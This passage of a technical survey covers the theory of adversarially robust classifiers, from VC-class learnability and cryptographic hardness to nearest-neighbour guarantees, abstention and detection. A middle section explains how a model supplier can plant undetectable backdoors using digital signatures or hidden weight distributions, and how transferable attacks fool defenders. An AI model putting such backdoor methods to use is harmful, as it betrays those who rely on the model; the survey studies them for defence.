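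Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2019), in *VC Classes are Adversarially Robustly Learnable, but Only Improperly*, showed that this can fail when there is an attacker, even for a VC dimension of 1. In rough outline, their construction starts with 300 legitimate messages, so far apart that an attacker cannot turn any two of them into the same altered message. Each rule in the family has "holes" near 100 of these messages, where it wrongly labels one altered version of the message as spam. It labels everything else legitimate. No two rules share a hole, which keeps the VC dimension at 1.

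Suppose only 200 of the messages occur in real mail and one rule has all its holes near the other 100, so it has no robust error. A learner that has seen 100 messages knows that they occur, but not which of the remaining 200 do. All the rules are correct on unaltered messages, so the learner gets nothing else from the examples. It has to pick a rule with 100 holes, and on average at least half of them are near messages that occur. The average robust error is therefore at least 50 in 200, or 25 per cent. The same argument applies to a learner with more examples if the task is larger.

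The problem arises because the learner must pick a single rule from the family. A majority vote of any three rules removes the holes, because no altered message lies in a hole of more than one of them. The vote is not in the family, so this is called improper learning. Montasser and colleagues proved that for every family with a finite VC dimension, and every set of changes the attacker may make, some improper method learns robustly. But their bound on the number of examples needed could grow exponentially with the VC dimension.

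*Bagging Robustly Learns VC Classes with Linear Sample Complexity* (Montasser, 2026) reduced this to linear growth with a much simpler method. The method draws many random samples from the training set, finds a rule for each that makes no errors under attack on that sample, and takes a majority vote. If some rule in the family has no robust error, then with high probability the vote's robust error is at most a constant times *v*/*n*, where *v* is the VC dimension and *n* is the number of examples. Each rule may have weak points near most inputs, as in the example with holes, but the proof shows that for most inputs, only a small share of the rules err on any single altered version, so the majority still classifies it correctly.

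The number of rules in the vote grows with the dual VC dimension, which can be as large as 2^(*v*+1) − 1 for a family with VC dimension *v*. Montasser proved that for some families no method can succeed with fewer calls to the procedure that finds the rules, even with unlimited examples. For a VC dimension of 20, that is about two million training runs, though for half-spaces the number is only about as large as the VC dimension. The theorem also assumes that the procedure always finds a rule with the fewest errors under attack, which engineers only approximate when they train neural networks on attacked images.

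Lange and Vasilyan (2025), in *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals*, conclude from the 2019 result and similar work that robust and ordinary learning need essentially the same number of examples. This is compatible with Schmidt and colleagues' result because the general bounds cover the most difficult distributions, while Schmidt and colleagues studied a much easier task. For half-spaces with 10,000 features, the VC dimension is about 10,000, so the general bounds require at least that many examples with or without an attacker. In Schmidt and colleagues' task, an attacker can raise the number required from 1 to 10, which is still far below 10,000.

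### The true label of an altered input

All of these results treat an altered input as keeping its original label, although a large enough change can alter the true label, as cutting sales phrases does in the toy spam example. In *On the Hardness of Robust Classification* (2019), Pascale Gourdeau, Varun Kanade and colleagues analysed the stricter requirement that the classifier give each altered input its own true label.

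Suppose messages have many yes-or-no features, each present independently half of the time, and a message is spam only if it has all 20 features on a list that the learner does not know. About one message in a million is spam. An attacker who can change 10 features can turn 59 per cent of all messages into spam, because that many already have at least 10 of the 20.

A learner with 10,000 examples has probably seen no spam, so it has no evidence about which features are on the list. If two possible lists have no feature in common, then for more than half of all messages the attacker can produce a version that is spam according to the first list but not the second. Any classifier gets that version wrong for one of the lists, so its robust error is above 25 per cent for at least one list. To do better, the learner needs roughly a million examples.

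The same task is trivial if altered messages keep their original labels, because a filter that lets everything through misclassifies one message in a million and no attacker can change its output. Under this definition, the correct rule would have a robust error of 59 per cent.

The number of examples in this construction doubles with each feature added to the list, so a budget of *b* changes and a list of 2*b* features requires about 2^(2*b*) examples. If *b* grows only as the logarithm of the total number of features, the number of examples is a manageable power of that total. If *b* grows faster, there are soon too many examples to collect. Gourdeau and colleagues proved that rules of this kind are efficiently learnable when *b* grows no faster than this logarithm, as long as changing one feature never alters an input's probability by more than a constant factor. Without any assumption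 about the distribution, even a budget of one change can make robust learning impossible, because the examples may never include the inputs that an attacker would produce.

### Tasks on which fast learning fails

A few hundred examples may contain enough information to determine a robust classifier, even when no computer could find it in a practical amount of time. Sébastien Bubeck, Yin Tat Lee and colleagues constructed such a task in *Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (2019), assuming that factoring large numbers is hard. In *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results* (2019), Akshay Degwekar, Preetum Nakkiran and Vinod Vaikuntanathan constructed one under the more general assumption that one-way functions exist. These functions are easy to compute but hard to invert, and modern encryption relies on them.

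The idea is to give the learner an easy clue that an attacker can spoil and a reliable clue that only the holder of a secret key can read. A keyed function *F* turns a string of bits *r* into a single bit. With the key, this is quick to compute. Without it, nobody can predict the bit for a new string noticeably better than by guessing, unless they run for an infeasibly long time. Each input has three parts:

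- the label, written openly in the first position;
- a random string *r*;
- the bit *F*(*r*), flipped if the label is 1.

The last two parts are repeated enough times that an attacker with a limited budget cannot damage them. Anyone can learn to classify these inputs by reading the first position, but the attacker can change that position. A classifier with the key ignores the first position, computes *F*(*r*) and compares the result with the stored bit to recover the label, which is fast and produces no errors under attack. If a learner without the key could do much better than guessing under attack, it could also predict *F*, which contradicts the assumption.

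Somewhat more than 128 examples are enough to identify a 128-bit key, since each example rules out about half of the remaining keys. But finding the key by trial would mean testing up to 3 × 10³⁸ keys. The learner is therefore limited by computation, and more examples would not help.

Degwekar and colleagues also proved a converse, that any task for which a robust classifier exists but can't be learned efficiently can be used to build cryptographic tools. It would be surprising if photographs or spam had this structure by accident, but nobody has ruled it out.

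### Checking a model that someone else trained

An outside supplier may deliberately hide a backdoor in a classifier. A backdoor is a secret way to change an input slightly so that the classifier assigns it the class the supplier wants. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues showed how to do this.

One of the two backdoor constructions uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The supplier adds a component that looks for a valid signature in minor details of the input and changes the output when it finds one. The supplier can write a signature into almost any input, but a customer who can only submit inputs has no feasible way to produce one and so never sees the altered output. The second construction hides the backdoor even from a customer who has the model's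 weights and training data. It works for random Fourier features, a method that starts from randomly drawn weights. The supplier draws these weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern, and the proof assumes that a lattice problem from cryptography is hard.

Therefore, no fast test can accept every robust model and reject every non-robust one, because it would distinguish a robust model from its backdoored copy, which the constructions make infeasible. But a test that sometimes rejects robust models is still possible, and so is a method that removes backdoors without finding them. Goldwasser and colleagues found that randomised smoothing, which combines a classifier's outputs on many noisy copies of an input, can remove some undetectable backdoors, as Głuch, Turan and colleagues (2024) note in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*.

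Lange and Vasilyan designed a test that may reject robust models. Their learning algorithm produces classifiers with a fixed structure. The customer checks that the model has this structure, then tests each input. The test never accepts an input that a change within the budget could move to another class, and it accepts most inputs if the supplier used the algorithm. This deterministic version depends on the unproven but widely believed assumption that randomness never makes computation much faster. Without that assumption, the customer must do part of the construction and accept a small chance of error. In either case, the customer must trust the supplier about accuracy.

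Głuch and colleagues asked what is possible for tasks in general. They define three schemes:

- In a *watermark*, the owner of a model can produce inputs that look ordinary but that a thief using the model will answer wrongly.
- In a *defence*, the classifier's owner can flag any batch of inputs with many errors, without flagging ordinary batches.
- In a *transferable attack*, someone can produce ordinary-looking inputs that every efficient defender gets wrong, whatever model the defender trained.

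Every classification task that an algorithm can learn accurately in *T* steps has at least one of a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack. The proof sets up a game between an algorithm that plants watermarks and one that tries to remove them. Each side can choose from finitely many programs, so the game has an equilibrium in which neither side gains by changing its strategy. If the remover does well enough at this equilibrium, its strategy can serve as a defence. Otherwise, the planter's strategy gives a watermark or a transferable attack.

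The guaranteed defence is weak because it covers only attackers limited to *T*^(1/√log *T*) steps, which is about 80 steps if *T* is a trillion and the logarithm is base 2. For families with a finite VC dimension, however, Głuch and colleagues proved that an efficient defence exists against attackers with unlimited computing power. This defence examines inputs in batches, so it would also flag the copies in the repeated-mistake attack.

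Głuch and colleagues' example of a transferable attack relies on encryption. The inputs are points on a circle, a straight line separates the two classes, and half of the data are encrypted. The attacker learns roughly where the line is from the unencrypted half, picks points close to it and encrypts them. A defender cannot tell that these points are unusual. If the attacker has time to learn the line with an error of 1 per cent and the defender has time to reach 0.1 per cent, the defender still gets about 5 per cent of the attacker's inputs wrong. Głuch and colleagues also proved that any task with a transferable attack yields a cryptographic tool. They suspect that few practical tasks do, so they conjecture that safety-critical classification tasks have defences. The theorem doesn't prove this, because a task without a transferable attack may have a watermark rather than a defence.

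### How large a robust model has to be

Bubeck and Mark Sellke derived a different cost, in the size of the model, in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021). They considered a model with *p* adjustable parameters that fits *n* noisy training labels so closely that it has partly memorised the noise. A model's Lipschitz constant is the steepest rate at which its output changes with L2 distance. For inputs with *d* features, scaled to a length of about 1, they proved that this constant is at least about

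√(*nd*/*p*),

ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. The proof assumes that the inputs have the property behind the concentration theorems. Any single smooth function is then nearly constant over most inputs, so it is very unlikely to match random noise in the labels. A model that can represent only a limited number of functions therefore has to include steep ones in order to fit the noise.

CIFAR-10 has 50,000 training images with 3,072 numbers each, so *nd* is about 150 million. A model with 1.5 million parameters would have a Lipschitz constant of about 10, so somewhere its output could go from −1 to 1 over a distance of 0.2. Reducing the constant to 1 would require about 150 million parameters. This probably overstates the number needed, because photographs vary in far fewer than 3,072 independent ways.

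The law applies only to models that fit the noise. A half-space has only about *d* parameters and can be very smooth, because it does not fit every mislabelled example. The law also concerns a model's steepest point and does not determine how many inputs lie near that point, so a small model could still have a low robust error.

### Efficient learning when the data are Gaussian

The cryptographic tasks have artificial inputs, and robust learning can be much easier for simpler data. Lange and Vasilyan studied half-spaces with inputs from a family of distributions that includes the standard Gaussian. At most a fraction of about 0.8*r* of standard Gaussian inputs lie within a distance *r* of the boundary of any half-space, which is 0.8 per cent for *r* = 0.01.

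When some labels may be wrong in arbitrary ways, the fastest known method fits a polynomial to the labels and classifies inputs by its sign, rather than returning a half-space. The resulting classifier may be accurate but fragile. For example, the sign of the product of 100 features changes whenever any one feature crosses zero. With Gaussian inputs, 55 per cent are within 0.01 of such a change.

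Lange and Vasilyan corrected this in three steps. First, they fit the polynomial under a limit on how often random noise changes its value. Then they convert it to class labels, using up to four thresholds in different parts of the input space to keep the labels both accurate and stable. Finally, the classifier compares its output at each input with its outputs at random points nearby, and switches the label if too many of them disagree. The ordinary error is within a constant times ε of the best half-space's error, and the share of inputs within *r* of a change in output is at most a constant times *r* + ε. The running time is about *d* to the power 1/ε², the same as for the method without robustness.

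*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan, 2026) extended this from half-spaces to all robust rules under Gaussian data. A rule has boundary profile *K* if, for every *r*, at most a fraction *Kr* of inputs lies within distance *r* of its boundary. *K* is a constant for balls, grows as √log *m* for regions bounded by *m* flat surfaces, and is at most about the fourth root of *d* for convex sets in *d* dimensions. The paper's algorithm finds a classifier whose ordinary error is within ε of that of the best rule with profile *K*, and the fraction of inputs within *r* of the classifier's boundary is at most a constant times *Kr*. The classifier's robust error is at most the sum of its ordinary error and this fraction.

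Checking directly how much a polynomial varies within distance *r* of an input is computationally hard, so the algorithm adds an extra variable *a* and fits a polynomial *Q*(*x*, *a*). It requires *Q* to rise with *a* at least as fast as it can change with *x*. Moving from (*x*, *r*) to (*y*, 0), for any *y* within *r* of *x*, then cannot increase *Q*, because lowering *a* reduces *Q* by at least as much as changing *x* can raise it. Similarly, moving from (*x*, −*r*) to (*y*, 0) cannot decrease *Q*, so *Q*(*y*, 0) lies between *Q*(*x*, −*r*) and *Q*(*x*, *r*). If the threshold between the classes lies outside this interval, no change to *x* of size *r* or less can alter the output. Training therefore produces certificates of robustness for individual inputs, but the full algorithm enforces the requirement on *Q* only approximately, so the certificates are invalid for a small share of inputs.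 According to the paper, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed adding the variable, and the three researchers take responsibility for the proofs.

When *Kr* is no larger than about ε, the running time is about *d* to the power *K*²/ε². This nearly matches a lower bound that applies to a broad class of algorithms even when robustness is not required. For larger budgets, the exponent can rise to *K*²/ε⁴, and whether that is necessary remains open. In this setting, a classifier can be both accurate and robust, and requiring robustness adds little or nothing to the known running time. Learning still takes far too many steps for practical use, since *d* to the power 1/ε² is 10²⁰⁰ with 100 features and ε = 0.1.

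Lange and colleagues point out that without an assumption about the data, learning all rules with a given profile can require exponentially many examples. The inputs could be a huge set of points, all far apart, with arbitrary labels. A robust classifier then exists for every labelling, but one point's label gives no information about another's.

Their algorithm also lets a customer use a model from an untrusted supplier. The customer labels fresh Gaussian inputs with the supplied model and trains a replacement on them. Whether or not the original had a backdoor, the replacement is stable on all but a share of inputs no larger than a constant times *Kr*. If the original was close to a robust rule, the replacement approximately keeps its predictions, though it may misclassify some inputs with a hidden trigger. Lange and colleagues also describe a recent method by others that repairs a supplied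 model without assumptions about the distribution. The repaired model is robust only to changes smaller by a factor of √*d*, or about 55 for CIFAR-10 images, and no method can reduce that loss by more than logarithmic factors.

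## Conditions under which a learned classifier keeps its guarantee

A classifier that copies the class of the nearest training example can generalise and still keep a fixed guarantee, provided that the classes lie far apart and the examples are dense. Suppose that ordinary inputs of different classes are always at least 2*r* apart and that the training labels are correct. Take an input with a training example of its own class within distance *t*, and let an attacker move it by a distance *b*. By the triangle inequality, the altered input is at most *t* + *b* from that example and at least 2*r* − *b* from every example of another class. The nearest example therefore has the right class as long as

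*b* < *r* − *t*/2.

With *r* = 0.2 and *t* = 0.1, the classifier withstands every change smaller than 0.15 to an ordinary input that has an example of its own class within 0.1. Its robust error for such changes is therefore at most the share of ordinary inputs that have no such example. The rule is fixed and gives the right class to inputs outside its training data, so learning and static guarantees do not always conflict. Unlike the secure classifier of Grosse and colleagues, which also copies the label of the nearest example, it never abstains.

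In the toy mail stream, legitimate messages lie at (1, 5) and spam lies at (6, 2), (6, 5) and (4, 9), so the classes are at least 4 apart. A nearest-neighbour filter trained on the original ten messages still lets through (4, 9), which is 4 from the legitimate examples and 7 from the nearest spam example. A random sample of 150 messages contains all four kinds about 95 per cent of the time, and a filter trained on such a sample gives every message its original class after any change of 1 to each count. The original class is not always the true label of the changed message. If the spammer cuts one sales phrase from (4, 9), the judge would call the result legitimate, but the filter still blocks it.

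The number of examples needed grows quickly with the number of features. If every feature lies between 0 and 1, the space can be divided into cells of side 0.1, and any two inputs in the same cell are at most 0.1 apart in L∞ distance. There are 100 cells with two features and ten billion with ten. If ordinary inputs are spread evenly over the cells they occupy, an average of three examples per occupied cell leaves about 5 per cent of those cells without an example. Reaching that average takes at most 300 examples with two features and up to 30 billion with ten.

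Real inputs usually vary in fewer independent ways than they have features, which reduces the amount of training data needed. *Defending Against Adversarial Examples with K-Nearest Neighbor* (2019) cites a proof by Amsaleg and colleagues that, under certain assumptions, the robustness of nearest-neighbour rules depends on this smaller number, called the intrinsic dimension. Yang and colleagues found that the classes in common image data sets are separated at the perturbation sizes usually considered, so for photographs the harder condition to meet is probably having dense enough training data.

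Khoury and Hadfield-Menell (2018), in *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples*, tested a nearest-neighbour classifier on MNIST digits whose pixel values, which run from 0 to 1, could each be changed by up to 0.5. The classifier was 78 per cent accurate on altered images for which a robustly trained network's accuracy was 0 per cent. Its accuracy under the worst possible attack must be lower, because a change of 0.5 can turn every digit into the same grey square, and any classifier is then right about at most one class, or roughly 11 per cent of images. When Khoury and Hadfield-Menell designed an attack specifically for nearest neighbours, the altered images began to look like digits of the wrong class.

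### Uncertain labels

The nearest-neighbour argument fails if some training labels are wrong. Suppose each label has a 10 per cent chance of being wrong. There is then a 90 per cent chance that at least one of the 22 training examples nearest to an input has the wrong label, and an attacker who moves the input onto that example gets the wrong class. As the training set grows, the 22 nearest examples are closer to the input, so the attacker needs a smaller change.

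Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, proved that for any fixed number *k* of neighbours that vote on the class, the change an attacker needs shrinks to zero as examples accumulate, wherever the class is uncertain given the input. Ordinary accuracy may stay high even so. With one neighbour and 10 per cent label noise, for example, the classifier still agrees with about 82 per cent of new labels. Grosse and colleagues cite this analysis for the case of unlimited samples.

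Where the class is certain, a fixed *k* is enough. Wang and colleagues proved that, with enough examples, the classifier becomes robust at every input surrounded by a single class out to slightly more than the budget. Their formula for a sufficient number of examples is very conservative, giving about 1.2 billion for two features, one neighbour and neighbourhoods that each contain 1 per cent of inputs.

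Letting more neighbours vote averages out the noise. If the number of neighbours, *k*, grows at least as fast as √(*dn* log *n*), for *n* training examples with *d* features, the classifier becomes robust wherever the most accurate possible rule is robust. But with 10,000 examples and 784 features (the number of pixels in an MNIST image), *k* would be about 8,500 if the constant factor is 1, so most of the training set would vote on every input.

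Wang and colleagues therefore proposed cleaning the training set and classifying each input by its single nearest neighbour. Their method first keeps each example whose label matches a clear majority of the examples around it, provided that every example within distance *r* has the same label and also matches a clear majority around it. It then adds back as many other examples as it can without leaving opposite labels within *r* of each other. According to a lemma in the paper, an input within τ of an example kept in the first step withstands changes of up to *r* − 2τ. This is twice the bound that the triangle inequality supports, *r*/2 − τ. Suppose *r* is 1 and the examples form two tight clusters of opposite classes, 1.01 apart. An input at the centre of one cluster changes class after a move of about 0.505, but for τ = 0.01 the lemma gives a bound of 0.98. The designer therefore has to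 set *r* to at least twice the largest change the classifier must withstand.

In tests, the cleaned classifier beat the ordinary one on data with two and seven features. On MNIST images of the digits 1 and 7, with only 2,000 training images, it was slightly less accurate under small changes to the images and more accurate under large ones. This fits the theory, which assumes that training examples are dense.

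### Accurate methods that stay fragile

Some learning methods remain fragile even with separated classes, correct labels and unlimited data. In *When are Non-Parametric Methods Robust?*, Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2020) give the example of a histogram classifier, which divides the space into cells and assigns each cell the majority class of its examples. Half of the inputs are positive and spread evenly between 0 and 0.25, and half are negative and spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. The cell from 0.25 to 0.5 always stays empty, and the method labels empty cells negative by default, so a small change to a positive input near 0.25 can cause it to be labeled negative.

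An attacker who can shift an input by up to 0.1 can push any positive input above 0.15 into the empty cell. Such inputs make up 40 per cent of the positives, so the robust error is 20 per cent, while the ordinary error is practically zero. A nearest-neighbour rule would put the boundary near 0.375 and make no errors under the same attack. The weakness comes from the default label for empty cells, which the designer could change.

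Kernel classifiers can fail in a different way, because they weight every training example by its distance from the input and the weight may fall too slowly. Suppose 10 per cent of inputs lie at −1 and are negative, and 90 per cent lie at 1 and are positive. Let the weight at distance *u* be 1/(1 + *u*/*h*), where *h* shrinks towards zero as the training set grows. At −1 the negative examples eventually outweigh the positive ones, because their distance is zero. An attacker who moves the input to −0.7 puts it 0.3 from the negative examples and 1.7 from the positive ones, so each negative example has nearly six times the weight of a positive one. The input is still classified as positive, because the positive examples are nine times as numerous. If the weight fell as fast as a normal curve, the total weight of the positive examples would become negligible beside that of the negative ones as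 *h* shrank.

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri use the same two points but a weight that never falls below 0.96. The resulting classifier gets even the unaltered input at −1 wrong, so the example does not support their claim that an accurate method can be fragile. Their general theorem does not depend on the example. A method of this kind becomes robust on separated classes if the total weight of distant training examples vanishes at every input the attacker can reach. Ordinary accuracy only requires that weight to vanish at typical inputs. Nearest neighbours meet the stronger condition even with *k* = 1, and so do kernels whose weight falls faster than any power of the distance.

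If the classes overlap, the designer can separate them by removing training examples. In 2019 Yang and colleagues proposed removing as few as possible so that the remaining examples with opposite labels are more than 2*r* apart. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri proved that nearest neighbours trained on this pruned set approach the lowest robust error any classifier can have. The best robust rule may differ greatly from the most accurate one. For example, if the likelier class alternates in strips narrower than the attacker's budget, an attacker can change the most accurate rule's answer at every input, while a classifier that always gives the same answer is right about half the time with or without an attacker.

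Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri tested both methods on artificial data shaped like two interlocking half-moons. Without noise, the nearest-neighbour rule's accuracy under attack approached 100 per cent as the training set grew, while the histogram's fell to about 50 per cent. With noise and pruning, accuracy under attack was about 80 per cent for the nearest-neighbour rule and 70 per cent for the histogram. They conclude that training methods are mostly responsible for the weakness of classifiers of this type. The evidence supports this for large samples, but with ten features a shortage of examples can be enough to break the guarantee.

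### Abstaining when an attacker distorts the features

A neural network converts an image into features before it chooses a class. A tiny change to the image can change those features greatly, so separation between the original images offers little protection. In *On the Power of Abstention and Data-Driven Decision Making for Adversarial Robustness*, Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2020) studied an attacker who can move the features any distance, but only along a random line or within a random subspace. They proved that a classifier can withstand this attacker only if it is able to abstain.

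A classifier that assigns a class to every input loses its guarantee, however far apart the classes are. Consider a ball around the data so large that all ordinary inputs lie close to its centre relative to its radius. At least one class fills no more than half of the ball's volume. From almost any input of that class, a random direction therefore leads to a point of a different class with a probability of nearly one half. A classifier with a flat boundary is even weaker, because almost every line crosses the boundary somewhere.

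Suppose the classifier gives an input the class of its nearest training example if that example is within a distance τ, and abstains otherwise. To succeed, the attacker's line has to pass within τ of an example of another class. If that example is ten times as far away as τ, the chance of this is 6.4 per cent in two dimensions, 0.5 per cent in three and about 3 in ten billion in ten. With 50,000 such examples, the total chance in ten dimensions is at most about 1 in 77,000. High dimension helps the defender here because the attacker cannot choose the line's direction.

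Balcan and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 images, each represented by 512 features, with an attacker restricted to one random line. They computed the best attack exactly. In some versions, they first removed training examples closer than τ to an example of another class.

| Classifier | Wrong on ordinary images | Wrong under attack | Abstains on ordinary images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat boundaries, always answers | 5.6% | 100% | 0% |
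| τ = 3, all examples kept | 5.7% | 60.5% | 0.0% |
| τ = 2, all examples kept | 5.7% | 33.4% | 0.0% |
| τ = 3, close examples removed | 1.9% | 2.8% | 10.6% |
| τ = 2, close examples removed | 4.1% | 4.8% | 3.3% |

In the last row, the error under attack falls below 5 per cent when the classifier abstains on about one ordinary image in 30. These features were learned with labels. With features learned without labels, the most robust version abstained on a third of ordinary images.

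The guarantee depends on the attacker being able to move the features only along a random line. Balcan and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who can move the features any distance in any direction always wins, because he can move them onto a training example of another class. Real attackers choose how to change the input, and nobody knows how much control over the features this gives them.

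### Arbitrary inputs in a batch

An attacker does not have to start from an ordinary input. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) proves a guarantee for test inputs of any kind, with no perturbation budget. The guarantee assumes that the true rule belongs to a known family with finite VC dimension. The classifier must be able to abstain, and it must receive a whole batch of unlabelled test inputs before choosing which ones to abstain on. Without the batch, it could not withstand the repeated-mistake attack.

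The Rejectron algorithm picks a rule that fits the training data, then searches the family for another rule that agrees with it on every training message but disagrees on more than a set share ε of the batch. It abstains wherever the two rules differ and repeats the search on the remaining messages until no such rule is left. Suppose the family is "spam if *s* ≥ *t*", the training messages have one or six sales phrases, and Rejectron has picked *t* = 5, while the judge's rule is *t* = 4. In a batch of 1,000 messages, 300 are spam with four sales phrases. The search finds a rule such as *t* = 4, so Rejectron abstains on those 300 messages.

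The judge's rule is in the family and fits the training data, so it is always a candidate in this search. When the search ends, the judge's rule can disagree with the algorithm's rule on at most a fraction ε of the batch, which limits the errors. The algorithm also never abstains on a training message, because all the rules it finds agree there. By a VC-dimension argument, it therefore seldom abstains on new ordinary messages.

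With *n* training examples, *n* test inputs and a VC dimension of *d*, the best choice of ε keeps both the share of wrong answers in the batch and the share of ordinary inputs left unclassified below

√(2*d* log₂(2*n*)/*n*) + log₂(1/δ)/*n*,

except with probability δ. For *d* = 1 and *n* = 100,000, this is about 1.9 per cent. An attacker who knows the algorithm, the training data and the true rule can therefore get at most about 1,900 wrong answers accepted in a batch of 100,000. Copying one mistake against a fixed classifier would get nearly 100,000.

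The bound is much weaker for larger families. For half-spaces with 10,000 features, a million examples give a bound of 65 per cent. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that for some families, no algorithm can do much better. Halving the bound takes roughly four times as many labelled examples and test inputs. If the best rule in the family is wrong on 1 per cent of inputs, no algorithm can guarantee that both shares stay below 3.5 per cent.

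The researchers also simulated the repeated-mistake attack on handwritten letters. For each of eight letters, the attacker made 3,000 copies of one misclassified image, slightly changing one pixel in each copy. These copies made up half of the test set. SelectiveNet, an existing classifier that decides where to abstain before it sees any test inputs, had an error rate of 77 per cent on this set. On ordinary letters, a simplified version of the new method, which trains a second classifier to tell training images from test images, made few errors and seldom abstained.

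Designers can state this guarantee before deployment, but it does not apply to a fixed classifier, because the decision to abstain depends on the other inputs in the batch. A service that must answer immediately can only run the check afterwards. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest a daily review that flags doubtful images, which would come too late for people who had already seen them.

The algorithm also relies on a procedure that finds the rule with the fewest errors, which is computationally hard for many families of rules. *Learning Neural Networks with Distribution Shift* (Gautam Chandrasekaran, Adam Klivans and colleagues, 2025) gave efficient algorithms for some neural networks in a coarser setting, where the learner either produces a classifier with low error on the test distribution or rejects the test data as a whole. In that setting, an attacker who can add enough strange inputs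 could stop the classifier from answering anyone.

### Inputs injected into a stream

In *Adversarial Resilience in Sequential Prediction via Abstention*, Surbhi Goel, Steve Hanneke and colleagues (2023) studied inputs that arrive one at a time. Most come from a fixed distribution, but an attacker may insert others at any time. The learner sees the true label after each answer. Abstaining counts as an error only on inputs the attacker didn't insert.

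The simplest case is a filter with a single score, where every message above an unknown threshold is spam. The labels seen so far narrow the threshold to an interval. When a message's score falls inside the interval, it splits the interval in two, and the filter classifies the message as if the threshold were in the part that contains more ordinary mail. If the filter is wrong, the threshold is in the other part, so each mistake at least halves the share of ordinary mail that falls in the interval. Once that share is below one in a million, the filter abstains on every message inside the interval.

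In a stream of a million messages, this filter makes at most 20 mistakes and abstains on at most one ordinary message on average, no matter how many messages the attacker inserts. A filter that always answered could be wrong about every inserted message, because an attacker who knows the threshold can keep choosing scores between the threshold and the filter's current guess of it.

The filter needs the distribution of ordinary mail to determine when the interval is small enough. Goel and colleagues proved error bounds for every family of classifiers with finite VC dimension when the learner is given this distribution. Without it, their guarantee covers families with a VC dimension of 1. In both cases, the defence changes with every label, and someone must supply correct labels for hostile inputs.

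### From a good detector to a robust classifier

Abstention helps less against an attacker with a fixed budget. Florian Tramèr (2022) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that anyone with a classifier that withstands changes of size ε by abstaining can build one that withstands changes of size ε/2 without abstaining.

Suppose the abstaining classifier labels an original input correctly and, for every altered version within distance ε, either gives the right class or abstains. An attacker moves the input by at most ε/2. The new classifier searches the inputs within ε/2 of the one it receives until it finds one that the abstaining classifier accepts, then returns that input's class. The search always succeeds because the original is within range. Any input it finds is at most ε from the original, so the returned class is right. The new classifier's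 robust error at ε/2 is therefore no higher than the share of inputs on which the abstaining classifier fails at ε, counting abstention on an unaltered input as a failure.

The search is usually impractical. For example, a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and changing each by up to 4 brightness levels gives about 10²⁹³¹ candidates. Tramèr used the result mainly to check published claims. For 11 of the 13 detectors he examined, the reported performance would imply that there is a classifier far more robust than any known one, though possibly a very slow one.

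The construction needs no extra training examples, so a lower limit on the examples needed for robust classification also applies to detection at twice the budget. In the task that Schmidt and colleagues designed, for example, a learner with too few examples to classify robustly at a budget of 0.25 cannot get a reliable classifier at 0.5 by letting it abstain.

This does not contradict the result of Balcan and colleagues, in which a classifier fails without abstention and succeeds with it. If the new classifier were given the attacker's random line, it could search along that line and find the original class. Without the line, it would have to search in every direction, and it would find training examples of every class. Tramèr's argument works for a distance budget because the defender knows in advance which originals could have produced the altered input.

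### Tolerating a small share of bad changes

A designer can also offer a weaker guarantee. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (Robey, 2024) covers probabilistic robustness, which requires a classifier to give the right class for most changes within the budget instead of all of them. If the tolerance is 1 per cent, a classifier meets this requirement at an input when a randomly drawn change fools it at most 1 per cent of the time.

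Guarding against random changes can take far fewer training examples than guarding against an attacker. In Schmidt and colleagues' task with 10,000 features, an attacker who can change each feature by up to 0.5 defeats a classifier trained on one example. Pushing every feature in the harmful direction lowers the classifier's sum by about 20,300. Random changes of the same maximum size mostly cancel, and only 1 per cent of them lower the sum by more than about 340. The same classifier therefore fails the 1 per cent test at only about one input in 10,000.

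Another example is the family of rules with "holes" that Montasser and colleagues constructed. Each rule mislabels one altered version of some messages. If each hole covers less than 1 per cent of the possible changes to a message, every rule in the family passes the test, and the learner can pick any of them without seeing a training example.

Vinod Raman, Unique Subedi and Ambuj Tewari (2023) proved in *On Proper Learnability between Average- and Worst-case Robustness* that a learner who must pick a rule from the family can still fail under this weaker requirement, even if the VC dimension is finite. For example, suppose all the rules with holes also share an error region that covers exactly 1 per cent of the changes to each message. This region uses up the tolerance, so any additional hole, however small, makes a rule fail. The learner again has to find out which messages occur.

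Probabilistic robustness guarantees security only against attackers who cannot choose their changes well. At a tolerance of 1 per cent, an attacker who tries random changes may need only 100 attempts on average to fool the classifier. An attacker with a copy of the classifier from Schmidt and colleagues' task can tell from its weights which way to change each feature, and can succeed on the first attempt.

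## Experiments on trained classifiers with a fixed guarantee

Alongside the Gaussian process theorem, Grosse and colleagues ran experiments in which they varied one setting, the lengthscale, and counted the attacks that each process resisted. A long lengthscale makes the output flatter, so they expected an attacker to need larger changes to the input to alter the class. Their processes offered no guarantee about any particular input. Other researchers have since built large classifiers that offer such a guarantee, and have measured how many test images it holds for.

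### Gaussian processes under borrowed attacks

Grosse and colleagues used six data sets: malicious files (Hidost), Android malware (Drebin), spam, forged banknotes, and two collections of digit images, from which they took pairs of digits such as 3 and 8. They trained each process on 500 to 1,500 examples. For every task, they chose a short and a long lengthscale that gave similar ordinary accuracy.

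They altered inputs to fool other models (neural networks, a linear classifier and a substitute Gaussian process) and counted how many also fooled these processes, but designed no attacks against the processes themselves. Transferred attacks often work because models trained for the same task tend to share mistakes. Some attacks took a single step, shifting every feature by the same amount in whichever direction raised the other model's error. Others took many small steps to find the smallest change that would fool it.

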